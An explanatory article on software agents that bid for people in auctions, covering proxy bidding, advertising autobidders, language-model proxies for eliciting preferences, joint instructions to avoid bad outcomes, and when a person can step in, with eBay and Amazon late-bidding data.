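# Delegated bidding agents and human intervention in automated auctions

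## Auctions and the software that bids in them

An auction sells something by collecting bids and applying a fixed rule to decide who wins and what the winner pays. A bidding agent is software that places bids for a person or firm, called the principal. The simplest agents, such as eBay's automatic bidding, only raise an offer step by step. The most complex are built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and look for goods, negotiate for them and pay. Economists developed most of auction theory for people who bid for themselves. When an agent bids, the principal chooses what to tell it and the agent chooses the bids. Some of the theory's results apply to this arrangement better than others.

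### Values and formats

Auction theory starts with what the item is worth to each bidder. With private values, such as for a camera someone wants for their own use, each bidder knows their own value and would not change it after learning a rival's. Bidders for an oil lease are all estimating the value of the same oil, and each would revise their estimate after seeing another's test drilling results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) notes that most real auctions combine the two, but private values are the place to begin. The winner's surplus is the item's value to them minus the price they pay, and a loser's surplus is zero.

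In an ascending (or English) auction, bids rise in the open until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder wins and pays their final bid. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction also uses sealed bids, but the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. Online advertising uses both sealed formats. Search engines sell advertising space using versions of the second-price rule, while Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

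A combinatorial auction accepts bids on bundles. For example, a traveller might value two hotel nights at $300 together but at nothing separately. In two separate auctions, bidding $300 on each night risks paying up to $600, and bidding $150 on each risks winning only one, useless night. A single $300 bid for the pair avoids both risks. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices. A continuous double auction makes a trade as soon as a buyer's bid matches or exceeds a seller's asking price. The trade takes the price of the offer that was already standing, so a buyer who bids $65 when a seller is asking $60 pays $60.

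### When it pays to bid one's true value

Say a camera is worth $100 to Ana and $80 to Ben. Under the second-price rule, if both bid their true values, Ana wins, pays $80 and has a surplus of $20. If she cuts her bid to $90, nothing changes, since Ben's bid sets the price. If she cuts it to $75, she loses the camera and the $20 surplus. Ben cannot do better either, because a bid of $95 still loses, and with a bid of $110 he pays $100 for a camera worth $80 to him.

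If the highest rival bid is p, Ana gains 100 − p by winning and nothing by losing, so she wants to win when p is below 100 and lose when it is above. A bid of exactly $100 does this for every possible p, so she doesn't need to know anything about Ben. Economists call an arrangement truthful, or incentive-compatible, when nobody gains by misstating their value. The economist William Vickrey gave this argument for the second-price auction in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), on the condition that the bidders do not collude.

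Under the first-price rule, Ana's surplus is zero if she bids her full value of $100, whether she wins or loses. If she knew that Ben would bid $80, she could bid $81 and keep $19, but she does not know his bid. Vickrey solved the simplest version of this problem, in which N bidders draw their values evenly from the same range, starting at zero. If the others all bid (N − 1)/N of their value, each bidder does best to do the same, which means bidding half when there are two bidders.

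Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $200, and Ana's is $100. Ben bids half his value, so Ana's bid of b beats his whenever his value is below 2b, which has probability b/100. Her expected surplus is therefore (100 − b) × b/100, which is $21 for a bid of $30, $25 for $50, $16 for $80 and nothing for $100. Against four rivals instead of one, her best bid would rise from $50 to $80.

In this example, shading does not lower the seller's expected price, which is about $67 under either rule. But a first-price bidder has to estimate what rivals will do, and Vickrey counted avoiding such estimates among the main advantages of the second-price method. Software that bids under a second-price rule therefore needs only one number from its principal, whereas a first-price agent also needs some view of the competition.

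### The proxy bid, step by step

eBay's own software works from one number. The bidder enters the highest price they are willing to pay, and eBay bids for them in increments, by just enough to keep them in the lead. That maximum is a proxy bid. The increment grows with the price: eBay's *Automatic bidding* lists 50 cents for prices from $5 to $24.99, $1 from $25 to $99.99 and $2.50 from $100 to $249.99. For the camera, with an opening price of $50, the bidding might go like this:

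1. Ana enters a maximum of $100. Nobody is bidding against her, so the price stays at $50.
2. Ben bids $60. The software answers for Ana with $61, and Ben learns at once that he is behind.
3. Ben enters $80, his full value. The software takes Ana's bid to $81.
4. Ben stops. Ana pays $81 and has a surplus of $19.

If Ben had entered his $80 first and Ana her $100 afterwards, the price would also have been $81. The last step can be smaller than the full increment. If Ana's maximum had been $80.40, she would have won at that price.

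Her $100 maximum won her the auction but did not affect the price, which was Ben's maximum plus a dollar. Apart from the increment, this is the second-price rule, and the case for reporting one's true value still applies. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, describes entering a proxy bid of $800 for some used software on eBay and getting it for $550. The eBay format differs from a second-price auction in that the bidding is open. Ben can watch the price and reconsider his maximum, which is one reason some eBay bidders wait until the last moments.

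The method is much older than computers. In 1878 the New York stamp dealer William P. Brown offered to have postal bids represented in the saleroom. If the postal bids were 20 and 25 cents, the auctioneer would open at 21 cents for the higher bidder and go up to 25 only if someone in the room bid higher. By 1897 Brown was holding auctions without a saleroom. His catalogue explained that if a lot drew offers of $1.60, $2 and $10, the $10 bidder would get it for $2.10, the price that would have won it if all the competitors had been present. As Lucking-Reiley observes, stamp dealers had found the equivalence of the saleroom and postal formats more than sixty years before Vickrey proved it.

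### Four kinds of bidding agent

Bidding agents differ in how much they decide by themselves. This is usually clear from the report, which is what the principal has to tell the agent about values, goals or limits.

To place a proxy bid, the principal chooses a single item and gives the software a single maximum price. The software then needs only arithmetic to bid.

An advertiser may face an auction every time somebody types a query, which is too many to bid in by hand, so software called an autobidder places the bids. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*. The advertiser reports a goal and some limits, and the autobidder turns them into a separate bid for each query, using predictions of how each ad will perform. The goal might be as many sales as possible, and the limits a daily budget and an average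 cost of at most $20 per sale. At $20 per sale, an ad slot with a predicted 2 percent chance of a sale is worth 40 cents. Since the limit applies to the average, the autobidder can pay more than $20 per expected sale for some slots if it pays less for others.

Let v be the value of a slot, p the price paid for it, B the budget and τ the value the advertiser requires per dollar spent. The agent maximises Σv subject to Σp ≤ B and Σv ≥ τ·Σp, where the sums are over the slots it wins. Some autobidders instead maximise surplus, Σ(v − p), but a value-maximising agent's objective does not count unspent money. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) sets essentially the same value-maximising task, with the winner paying the runner-up's bid, and reduces it to continually retuning a few parameters. Either the advertising platform or an outside company may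 run the agent.

A **regret-minimising agent** takes a reported value from its principal and learns how to bid from a long run of similar auctions. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single fixed bid would have earned in hindsight. If the best fixed bid, 60 cents, would have earned $200 over 1,000 auctions, an agent that earned $190 has a regret of $10, or one cent per auction. A regret-minimising agent drives its average regret per auction towards zero. One standard method, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight on every possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have done well in the last auction, and draws the next bid at random in proportion to the weights. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found that when such agents bid against each other, principals can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents,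 even in a second-price auction.

A program can be both an autobidder and a regret-minimizing learner. Aggarwal and colleagues cover several autobidding algorithms with regret guarantees.

A language-model agent receives its instructions in ordinary prose, and whoever writes them decides how much to leave to the agent. In the auction experiments of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), each of three language-model bidders receives the rules, a private value between $0 and $49 and a format for the answer. It only has to submit a sealed bid or, in the clock version, stay in or drop out as the price moves. *BazaarBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated second-hand marketplace, leaves them far more to decide. The prompt supplies a persona and some goals and states that the agent can buy, sell, message other users, make offers and rate transactions. It instructs the agent to choose whatever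 actions "best reflect your current needs and inclinations", so the agent may decide whether to buy anything at all.

Written instructions can express almost any preference, but people easily leave things out. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish between preferences that the principal cannot spell out fully and those that the principal does spell out but the agent misreads. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things the principal cares about. Somebody selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer has to consider the commute, schools, layout and resale value, and would struggle to write all of it down.

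### From user agents to shopping agents

Companies and researchers were already building software to bid and negotiate for buyers in the late 1990s. The auction site OnSale had BidWatcher, which bid only as much as it needed to win, up to a buyer's maximum price. eBay told its customers that each of them had "a little magical elf" to bid for them. Tete-a-Tete, a research system from MIT, weighed price against features such as warranty and colour and negotiated with sellers' agents.

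Researchers wanted a harder problem than bidding on one item up to a set maximum. In the summer of 2000, a group led by Michael Wellman and Peter Wurman ran the first Trading Agent Competition from a server at the University of Michigan, with twenty-two agents entered. *ATTac-2000* (Stone, Littman and colleagues, 2001) describes the rules. In each fifteen-minute game, eight agents, each with eight simulated clients, bid in 28 simultaneous auctions. The clients wanted to travel to Boston, and an agent's score was the value of their trips minus what it had spent. Flights were unlimited, and their prices drifted at random. Each hotel had sixteen rooms a night, which went to the sixteen highest bidders, who all paid the sixteenth-highest bid. Agents traded entertainment tickets in continuous double auctions.

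A client needed a hotel room for every night of the trip, so an agent that had already bought the flights could lose about $1,000 in value if one room was missing. In the preliminary round only a few agents bid that much for a room. They got their rooms and paid far less than they had bid, because the sixteenth-highest bid, which set the price, was still low. Other teams noticed, and by the finals most agents were bidding this way. As a result, Stone and Greenwald (2000) report in *The First International Trading Agent Competition*, prices shot up in the closing moments and many scores were negative.

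ATTac-2000, the winner, used closing prices from earlier games to predict which hotels would become expensive, and avoided them. It averaged 3,398 points against 3,283 for the runner-up, but Stone and Greenwald treat the top four as a statistical tie, so the ranking is weak evidence of whose design was best. Stone and colleagues, who designed ATTac, wrote that eight copies of it would all favour the same rooms and lose heavily.

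This line of work extended to language models in 2023 with AucArena, which had them bid in ascending auctions. According to *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), AucArena found large gaps in skill between models, though the only opponent it supplied followed fixed rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers once used language-model agents mainly to simulate people but increasingly study them as delegates. It calls a setting where such delegates deal with one another an "LLM-agent market".

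Some retail sites accept AI shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November 2026. eBay has also begun blocking some agents. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had Muse summarise eBay's watch listings every day, until after some weeks the agent could no longer retrieve them. eBay's user agreement already prohibited agents that place orders without human review. Ana can therefore let eBay's own system bid up to $100 for her, but she would have to review a language model's order for the camera before it was placed.

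Even the elf rules out some outcomes once Ana enters her maximum, since she will not get the camera at $101 unless she comes back to raise it. An agent that shows her only three of four hundred cameras rules out far more. The first question is therefore what an agent excludes before its principal looks. The second is what the person can still decide, and when, since Ana can raise her maximum while the auction runs and, under some arrangements, could refuse the purchase after winning. Ben and the seller will respond to the answers. If Ben knows that Ana can back out, or that her agent learns from his bids, $80 may no longer be the right bid for him to enter.

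## How an agent narrows the possible outcomes

When Ana starts looking for a camera, she could end up with any of four hundred models, at many different prices, or with none. Narrowing means removing some of these outcomes before the final decision. If O is the set of outcomes still open, a narrowing step replaces it with a smaller set O′, and whoever decides last can choose only from O′. The principal loses nothing if O′ still contains an outcome as good for them as the best in O. The caps and budgets that advertisers set also narrow the possible outcomes.

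An agent can rule out an outcome if even a rough idea of the principal's values shows that it cannot be the best. Otherwise, the agent may have to ask the principal, and only questions whose answers could change the result are worth asking. Principals on different sides may also jointly instruct their agents to avoid an outcome that would be bad for all of them.

### Ruling options out with rough values

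Working out what something is worth takes effort. When London auctioned its bus routes, no operator could have calculated its costs for every combination of routes, so the transport authority held several rounds and let operators refine their bids as they learned about the competition. Parkes (2005), in *Auction design with costly preference elicitation*, uses this case to introduce proxies, which are agents that bid on incomplete information. For each item, a proxy holds lower and upper bounds on the item's value to the principal, and it asks for tighter bounds when it needs them.

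Suppose a buyer wants one of three packages: A, B, or AB, which contains both.

| Package | Value to the principal | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 to $60 | $30 | $10 to $30 |
| B | $50 to $55 | $46 | $4 to $9 |
| AB | $90 to $130 | $80 | $10 to $50 |

Even if B is worth the full $55, its surplus is only $9, while A's is at least $10, so the agent can drop B without asking the principal anything. The surplus ranges of A and AB overlap, so the agent asks the principal about those two. It does not need exact values. AB costs $50 more than A, so AB is the better buy whenever it is worth over $50 more. If the principal says that AB is worth at least $115, its surplus is at least $35, which exceeds A's maximum of $30, and the agent can bid for AB.

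Suppose item j has price p_j and its value to the principal lies between l_j and u_j. The agent drops j if u_j − p_j is less than l_k − p_k for some other item k. It also drops j if u_j is below p_j, since buying nothing would be better. It can bid for k without further questions once l_k − p_k is positive and exceeds u_j − p_j for every other item j. Parkes states the rule for bidders who want at most one item, but it also applies to packages when the principal will buy only one of them.

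These eliminations hold only at current prices. If rivals push A up to $32 and AB up to $82, the worst case for each falls to $8, and B, with a best case of $9, could again be the best choice. An agent that had permanently eliminated B would have made a mistake. It can, however, permanently eliminate an item whose price has passed its upper bound, because prices don't fall in an ascending auction. Parkes's proxies recheck their bounds each time the auction prompts them to bid or leave, and they treat the current price as final. Parkes adopts this simplification because nobody could solve the full strategic problem.

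An ascending auction also lets some bidders avoid working out their exact values. In one of Parkes's examples, three bidders value an item at $4, $8 and $12. The $8 bidder's agent has the exact value, while the other two agents have only ranges, $2 to $7 for the lowest bidder and $11 to $15 for the highest. In a sealed second-price auction, each agent would have to obtain an exact value before bidding. In an ascending auction, the price climbs to just above $8, the two lower bidders' agents leave, and the remaining agent wins for $8 without needing its bidder's exact value.

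### Asking only what could change the bid

Answering a question takes the principal time and thought, so the agent should ask only when the answer is worth more than that effort. Parkes starts by observing that more information can help only if it might change the bid. If an item is offered at $5 and the agent knows that it is worth between $6 and $9 to the principal, the agent has no reason to ask for a more exact value, because it should buy the item in any case.

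The decision is harder when the price falls between the bounds. Suppose the price is $5, the bounds are $3 and $8, and every value between them is equally likely. The expected value is $5.50, so without further information the agent should buy. But there is a 40 percent chance that the item is worth less than $5, with an average loss of $1 in those cases, so perfect information would be worth 40 cents. Suppose also that each question halves the range and costs the principal 5 cents' worth of effort. By Parkes's formula, two questions would gain about 25 cents and cost 10 cents, so the agent should ask.

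With bounds of $4 and $7, the expected value is again $5.50, but perfect information is worth only 17 cents. Asking two questions would gain about 9 cents and still cost 10, so the agent buys without asking, despite a one in three chance that the principal is overpaying. Dropping B in the earlier example could not hurt the principal as long as the bounds were right, but here the agent accepts some bad purchases because preventing them would cost more than it saved.

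Several groups have recently built this calculation into language-model agents. The agent in *Value of Information* (2026) estimates how much each question it might ask would improve its decision on average. It asks the question whose benefit most outweighs the burden of asking, and acts at once if no question is worth that burden. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can matter because it changes what the agent is permitted to do, even if it reveals nothing about preferences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting can itself be a way of asking, if the user can correct the result afterwards. This works well for a draft shopping list but less well for a winning bid, which the principal may be unable to take back.

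Parkes measured the savings in simulated auctions. Efficiency is the total value that the winners get from what they win, as a share of the highest possible total. With ten items and twenty bidders, ascending auctions reached the efficient result with 49 percent of the questions needed for full information, and with five bidders they needed 31 percent. Sealed auctions needed nearly all of those questions. In a single-item auction with thirty bidders, agents in both formats asked an average of one question each, but efficiency was 96.1 percent in the ascending auction and 92.1 percent in the sealed one. In the ascending auction, more of the questions went to bidders with high values, who were in contention.

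The saving is smaller when two bidders value an item almost equally, because no procedure can determine who should win without nearly exact values from both. Parkes's simulated bidders always had a true value within the bounds they gave, but real people may not.

### Proxies built on language models

Six items can form 63 packages, and few people would answer a question about each. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested whether a language model could work with fewer questions. In their design, the auctioneer communicates with bidders only through their proxies. Each proxy submits a list of packages with a value for each, and the auctioneer uses the lists to calculate prices and a division of the goods. Each proxy then reports whether its bidder is satisfied with their package at those prices. If not, the proxy revises its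 list, and the auctioneer calculates again.

A proxy can ask its bidder three kinds of question to fill in the list. In a value question, the proxy asks what a particular package is worth. In a demand question, it quotes prices and asks whether the bidder is happy with a package or would prefer another. In an open question, it uses ordinary language and might ask what the bidder wants the items for.

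The researchers compared their designs with an older method that uses no language model. In this method, a bidder who names a package they would prefer is asked for its value. The method then checks the items one at a time and discards any whose removal does not lower the value. Each language-model design below adds to the one before it.

| Proxy | Exchanges with the bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
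|---|---|
| Older method, fixed procedure | 10 |
| Language model chooses between value and demand questions | about 10 |
| Model also estimates values for packages nobody has asked about | 4 |
| Model also begins with one open question | 2 |

The savings came from letting the model estimate the answers to questions it had not asked, and an open-ended question at the start gave it more information for those estimates. Letting it choose the questions saved almost nothing. The proxies cut each estimate by a quarter to avoid overbidding.

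Guessing works less well as the auction nears full efficiency. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that switches to the older method after ten rounds and gradually shrinks its guesses towards zero. Its efficiency rises as fast as that of the guessing proxies at first, and it eventually reaches the best possible division of the goods. In a separate test with one bidder, the older method took about ten fewer exchanges than the hybrid to learn every value exactly.

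All 27 bidders were simulated, in groups of three, in sales of electronics, preserves, and scooters and bicycles. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the bidders and their proxies. Huang and colleagues checked that other models, given the same descriptions of the bidders, assigned similar values to the packages. Still, a model can probably predict the answers of a copy of itself more easily than a person's. The researchers also assume that bidders answer their proxies truthfully, and they leave misreporting and model errors to later work.

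*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model proxies in course allocation, where students want a combination of courses, and reports efficiency gains of up to 20 percent.

An agent can exclude outcomes using bounds based on the principal's figures or using its own guesses. When Parkes's proxy drops B, the principal's figures justify the decision. A language model that guesses a package's value too low can exclude it even though the principal never said anything against it. In *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026), which deals with institutions trading whole portfolios of securities, the model only helps to choose the questions. The final allocation depends on what the participants reported and on lower bounds that follow from their reports.

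### Removing outcomes that are bad for everyone

Some bad outcomes arise only when two agents interact. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may both hold out for a better price and lose a deal that both principals wanted. The principals could agree on a compromise beforehand, but if each expects their own agent to come out ahead, no compromise will look good to both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for joint instructions that are Pareto improvements, meaning they leave no principal worse off. The improvements are "safe" because this holds however the agents would otherwise have played, so nobody has to predict their play.

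In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative, who could be a person or software. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. An armed country can overrun an unarmed one, so having an army is better whatever the other side does, and by default both will arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. To avoid this, the countries jointly instruct their representatives to raise no army, but to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. In the table, the first number in each pair is for country 1 and the second is for country 2.

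| Choice | Result by default, with armies | Score given to the representatives under the instruction | Result for the countries under the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should demand or refrain just as they would have with armies. For the countries, the only difference is that a harmless dispute replaces the war.

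This argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions does not affect how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. The instructions must be binding and visible to the other side, and each must apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

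The assumption about names and scales is the easier one to doubt. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that people often use labels and context to coordinate, and language models are sensitive to both labels and scale. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When the actions were called Circle and Square, all four models mixed them erratically.

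Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, kept the labels but multiplied every payoff by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000, in 10,000 repeated games between copies of the same model. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, although in theory the scaling should change nothing. The instruction in the desert example changes what the actions are but not the payoffs, so the result about labels is more worrying for that example.

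It may be possible to build the required consistency into an agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business whose rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless the business leaves a market. The owner tells their agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the owner loses nothing if the rival carries out that threat.

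For this to work, the agent has to respond to a money-burning threat as it would to an ordinary one. The researchers had one call to the model detect a money-burning threat, a second translate it into an ordinary threat, and a third respond to the translation without seeing the original. If the translation is right, the response is the one the agent would have given to the ordinary threat. In 101 scenarios, separate calls and fine-tuning (further training on examples) both did far better than a simple instruction in the prompt, and separate calls had the fewest side effects. The rival must also believe that the agent works this way.

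The original approach also depends on having actions to remove. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Neither action is always worse, so the approach yields no improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use money to get around this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken, where a crash costs each of them $9 and every other result is worth a total of $6 to the two of them. They play the game only on paper and commit to a real outcome worth $6. They then pay each other whatever is needed to match the result on paper. A crash on paper should leave them with a total of −$18, so in that case they owe $24 to an outsider who bought the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, they crash on paper one time in 36, so the right is worth $24/36,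 or about 67 cents. The drivers split the sale price and avoid a real crash. In the researchers' tests on random games, payments between the players made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use.

A safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties who agree to it. If Ana and Ben instructed their agents not to bid against each other, both might be better off, but the seller would be worse off.

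### Preferences that form during the choice

All of these methods treat the principal's values as fixed before the agent starts. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often form their preferences while they are choosing. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that some boots run narrow, or that tread depth affects where they can safely walk. Asking this person how deep a tread they want is no use until somebody explains why it matters. People may be able to judge other features, such as a style of neckline, only when they see examples.

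This is a serious problem for elimination by bounds. In the earlier example, B's upper bound of $55 reflects what the principal knew when they gave it. If an explanation would have raised B's value to $65, B's surplus would be $19, more than A or AB is certain to provide, and the agent has dropped what may be the best package. The agent won't notice, because its bounds imply that no answer about B could change the bid, and the rule about questions therefore keeps it from bringing B up again.

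Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people shopping for a sweater with a simulated assistant. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. After seeing examples, they stated a preference in 85 percent of cases, and after an explanation, in 75 percent. The study was small and counted any preference that people wrote down, even one they might later have changed.

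The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly. Some of the shopper's preferences become available only after the agent gives a suitable example or explanation.

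Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it was given the full list of preferences at the start, and 27.6 percent of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. The best conversational result for any of the five models in any category was 56 percent, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five clothing recommendations 65 percent of the time, so some shoppers saw the right item and did not recognise it.

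The models asked many questions, but none explained technical features without being asked. When they showed examples, they tended to mention only features the shopper had already brought up. Replacing these descriptions with full catalogue entries raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 36 to 46 percent with no change to the model. Newer models may well do better.

CoShop's shoppers have a fixed target and never change their minds, so the benchmark tests only part of the objection. It shows that agents are poor at helping people discover preferences that its designers had set in advance. Real shoppers can also revise a preference they have stated, which would make eliminating options early even riskier.

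An agent could try to learn from what people choose instead of what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared agents working from people's written instructions with agents working from a small number of their past choices. People had trouble putting their preferences into words, and the choices were an effective substitute. But when participants chose between the two agents, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. In CoShop, giving two models the shoppers' purchase or rating histories did not meaningfully improve their results, possibly because past purchases reveal little about features a shopper has never had to consider.

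The objection does not rule out early elimination, since a principal will not want to examine four hundred cameras. But examples and explanations should come before the agent relies on an upper bound, and the agent should record what it dropped and why, so that the principal can bring an option back. Joint instructions are harder to reopen because they depend on neither side being able to withdraw. A principal who later changes their mind about which outcomes are bad may still be bound by the instruction.

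## When a person can step in

A step-in point is a moment when a person can change, approve or cancel what the agent does. If Ana's agent has dropped a camera from consideration, she can ask for it back, and if the agent is about to bid $90, she may be able to stop it. A person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the work, interrupt it or inspect the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the information and the delay differ between these positions. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person learns about the action but can't control it.

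### Five step-in points

For Ana's camera, the step-in points come in this order:

| Step-in point | What Ana knows by then | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting instructions | Roughly what the camera is worth to her, but not who else wants it | Everything, including whether to bid at all |
| Watching and pausing | The current price and, if the agent keeps a record, what it has dropped | Any bid the agent has not yet placed |
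| Changing a limit during bidding | That somebody else will pay nearly as much as her maximum, or more | The maximum, though often only upwards |
| Deciding in the last round | The few options left and their nearly final prices | Whether to make one more bid, and on what |
| Approving or cancelling after the win | The exact price | Whether to complete the purchase, if the rules let her refuse |

Ana has the least information at the point when she can change the most. Pausing the agent stops its next bid but leaves its last one standing. A bid on eBay is a binding contract, and eBay (2024) allows a bidder to retract one only if the bidder typed the wrong amount, such as $99.50 instead of $9.95, or the seller has significantly changed the description. In the final 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *How to retract a bid on eBay*, a bidder can retract only a bid placed within the last hour.

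Ana's ability to lower her maximum therefore depends on who holds it. If she enters $100 on eBay, she has committed herself to paying up to $100 and can retract the bid only for one of the two permitted reasons. If a separate agent holds the $100 and has so far bid only $61, she can cut its limit to $80 whenever she likes, because only the $61 bid binds her. However, this agent has to answer each new bid in time, and it cannot answer one that arrives in the last second.

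What happens if Ana does nothing also depends on the arrangement. eBay's software will finish the auction while she sleeps. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls a person in her position a "human-on-the-loop", someone who can block or alter a result that the process would reach without them. If the agent instead needs her approval before each bid, her silence stops the bidding, and she may lose a camera because she was in a meeting.

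*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. In an auction with binding bids, this means the important approval should come before the bid. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that, for a review, the software should pause the action, show the reviewer the context, record the decision and proceed accordingly. An agent can pause its own bidding this way, but the auction continues in the meantime. The paper also warns that people review less carefully when requests come too often or under time pressure.

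### Hard and soft closes

An auction with a hard close ends at a fixed time. A soft close extends the auction when a bid arrives near the end, so that others can respond. Saleroom auctions have always worked like a soft close, since the auctioneer brings down the hammer only when nobody will bid higher. Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran auctions under similar rules, except that eBay used a hard close and Amazon kept each auction open until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

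Suppose Ana, who values the camera at $100, enters only $60 and plans to raise her bid if somebody outbids her. The price stands at the opening $50. Five seconds before the close, Ben bids $80, his full value, and the price goes to $61. Under a hard close, Ana has no time to respond, so Ben gets the camera for $61, a surplus of $19, even though Ana values it more. Under Amazon's rule, she has ten minutes to see his bid and enter $100. She then wins at $81.

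Ben was sniping, which means bidding too late for anyone to respond. His bid would have failed if Ana had entered her maximum of $100 at the start, as eBay advised its customers to do. A hard close therefore hurts bidders who hold back part of their maximum so they can decide later, and these are the bidders who want a chance to step in late.

### What bidders did on eBay and Amazon

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 480 eBay and Amazon auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. They took 120 computer auctions and 120 antiques auctions from each site, with 2,279 bidders in all. Because a late bid extended Amazon's deadline, they timed each Amazon bid against the deadline that would have applied without that bid.

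| | eBay (hard close) | Amazon (soft close) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bidders' last bids that came in the final hour | 20% | 7% |
| Computer auctions with a bid in the final five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the final five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the final minute, out of 240 | 89 | 1 |
| Auctions with a bid in the final ten seconds, out of 240 | 29 | 0 |

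Some people bid late for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as procrastination or the use of search pages that list auctions about to end. But these habits should affect eBay and Amazon about equally, so they cannot explain the gap in late bidding between the two sites. Buyers and sellers also chose which site to use, so the users of the two sites may have differed. Roth and Ockenfels answer that such differences would not explain why more experienced bidders, as measured by their feedback ratings, bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon.

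They give three strategic reasons to snipe. One is Ben's, that somebody who raises their bid only when outbid has no time to respond to a late bid. Another is that experts may want to hide what they know. If a known dealer bids early on an old coin, other people learn that the coin is probably genuine and bid against the dealer. This would explain why sniping on eBay was more common for antiques than for computers, whose retail prices anyone could look up. *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2002) gives the example of an antique whose only bid came from a historical museum in Niagara Falls, five seconds before the close.

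The remaining reason to bid late depends on late bids sometimes getting lost. Suppose two bidders each value a coin at $100, and the opening price is $10. If both bid early, the price goes to about $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait until the last second, and each bid has a 20 percent chance of failing to register, each bidder has a 16 percent chance of being the only one whose bid arrives. That bidder pays $10 and gains $90, so waiting is worth $14.40 on average to each. The seller's expected revenue drops from about $100 to about $67. Each bidder waits because the other would answer an early bid at once.

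People who planned to bid at the last minute sometimes missed the close. Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction, and a fifth replied. Of these, 86 percent had at least once started a bid that did not arrive in time, and about 90 percent had sometimes planned to bid late and then been unavailable. The median respondent estimated each risk at 10 percent. Sniping software removes most of the risk of being unavailable, but bids can still fail. eSnipe, a service that placed bids in the closing seconds, failed to register 4.5 percent of them in September 2000.

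However, people who bid late may have decided much earlier. In the survey, 91 percent said late bidding was part of their plan from early on, and 88 percent knew early in the auction roughly what they would pay. An eSnipe customer could choose a maximum on Tuesday for a bid that the software placed on Sunday. The table therefore shows how often people kept their bids hidden until the end, though many of them had decided days earlier.

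Some bidders changed their minds at the end. When eSnipe came up for sale on eBay in late 2000, nobody bid until the last day of the ten-day auction. In the final minute the price rose from $25,300 to $35,877.77. The winner had already bid once, and raised that maximum by more than $10,000 with 14 seconds left.

### The laboratory test

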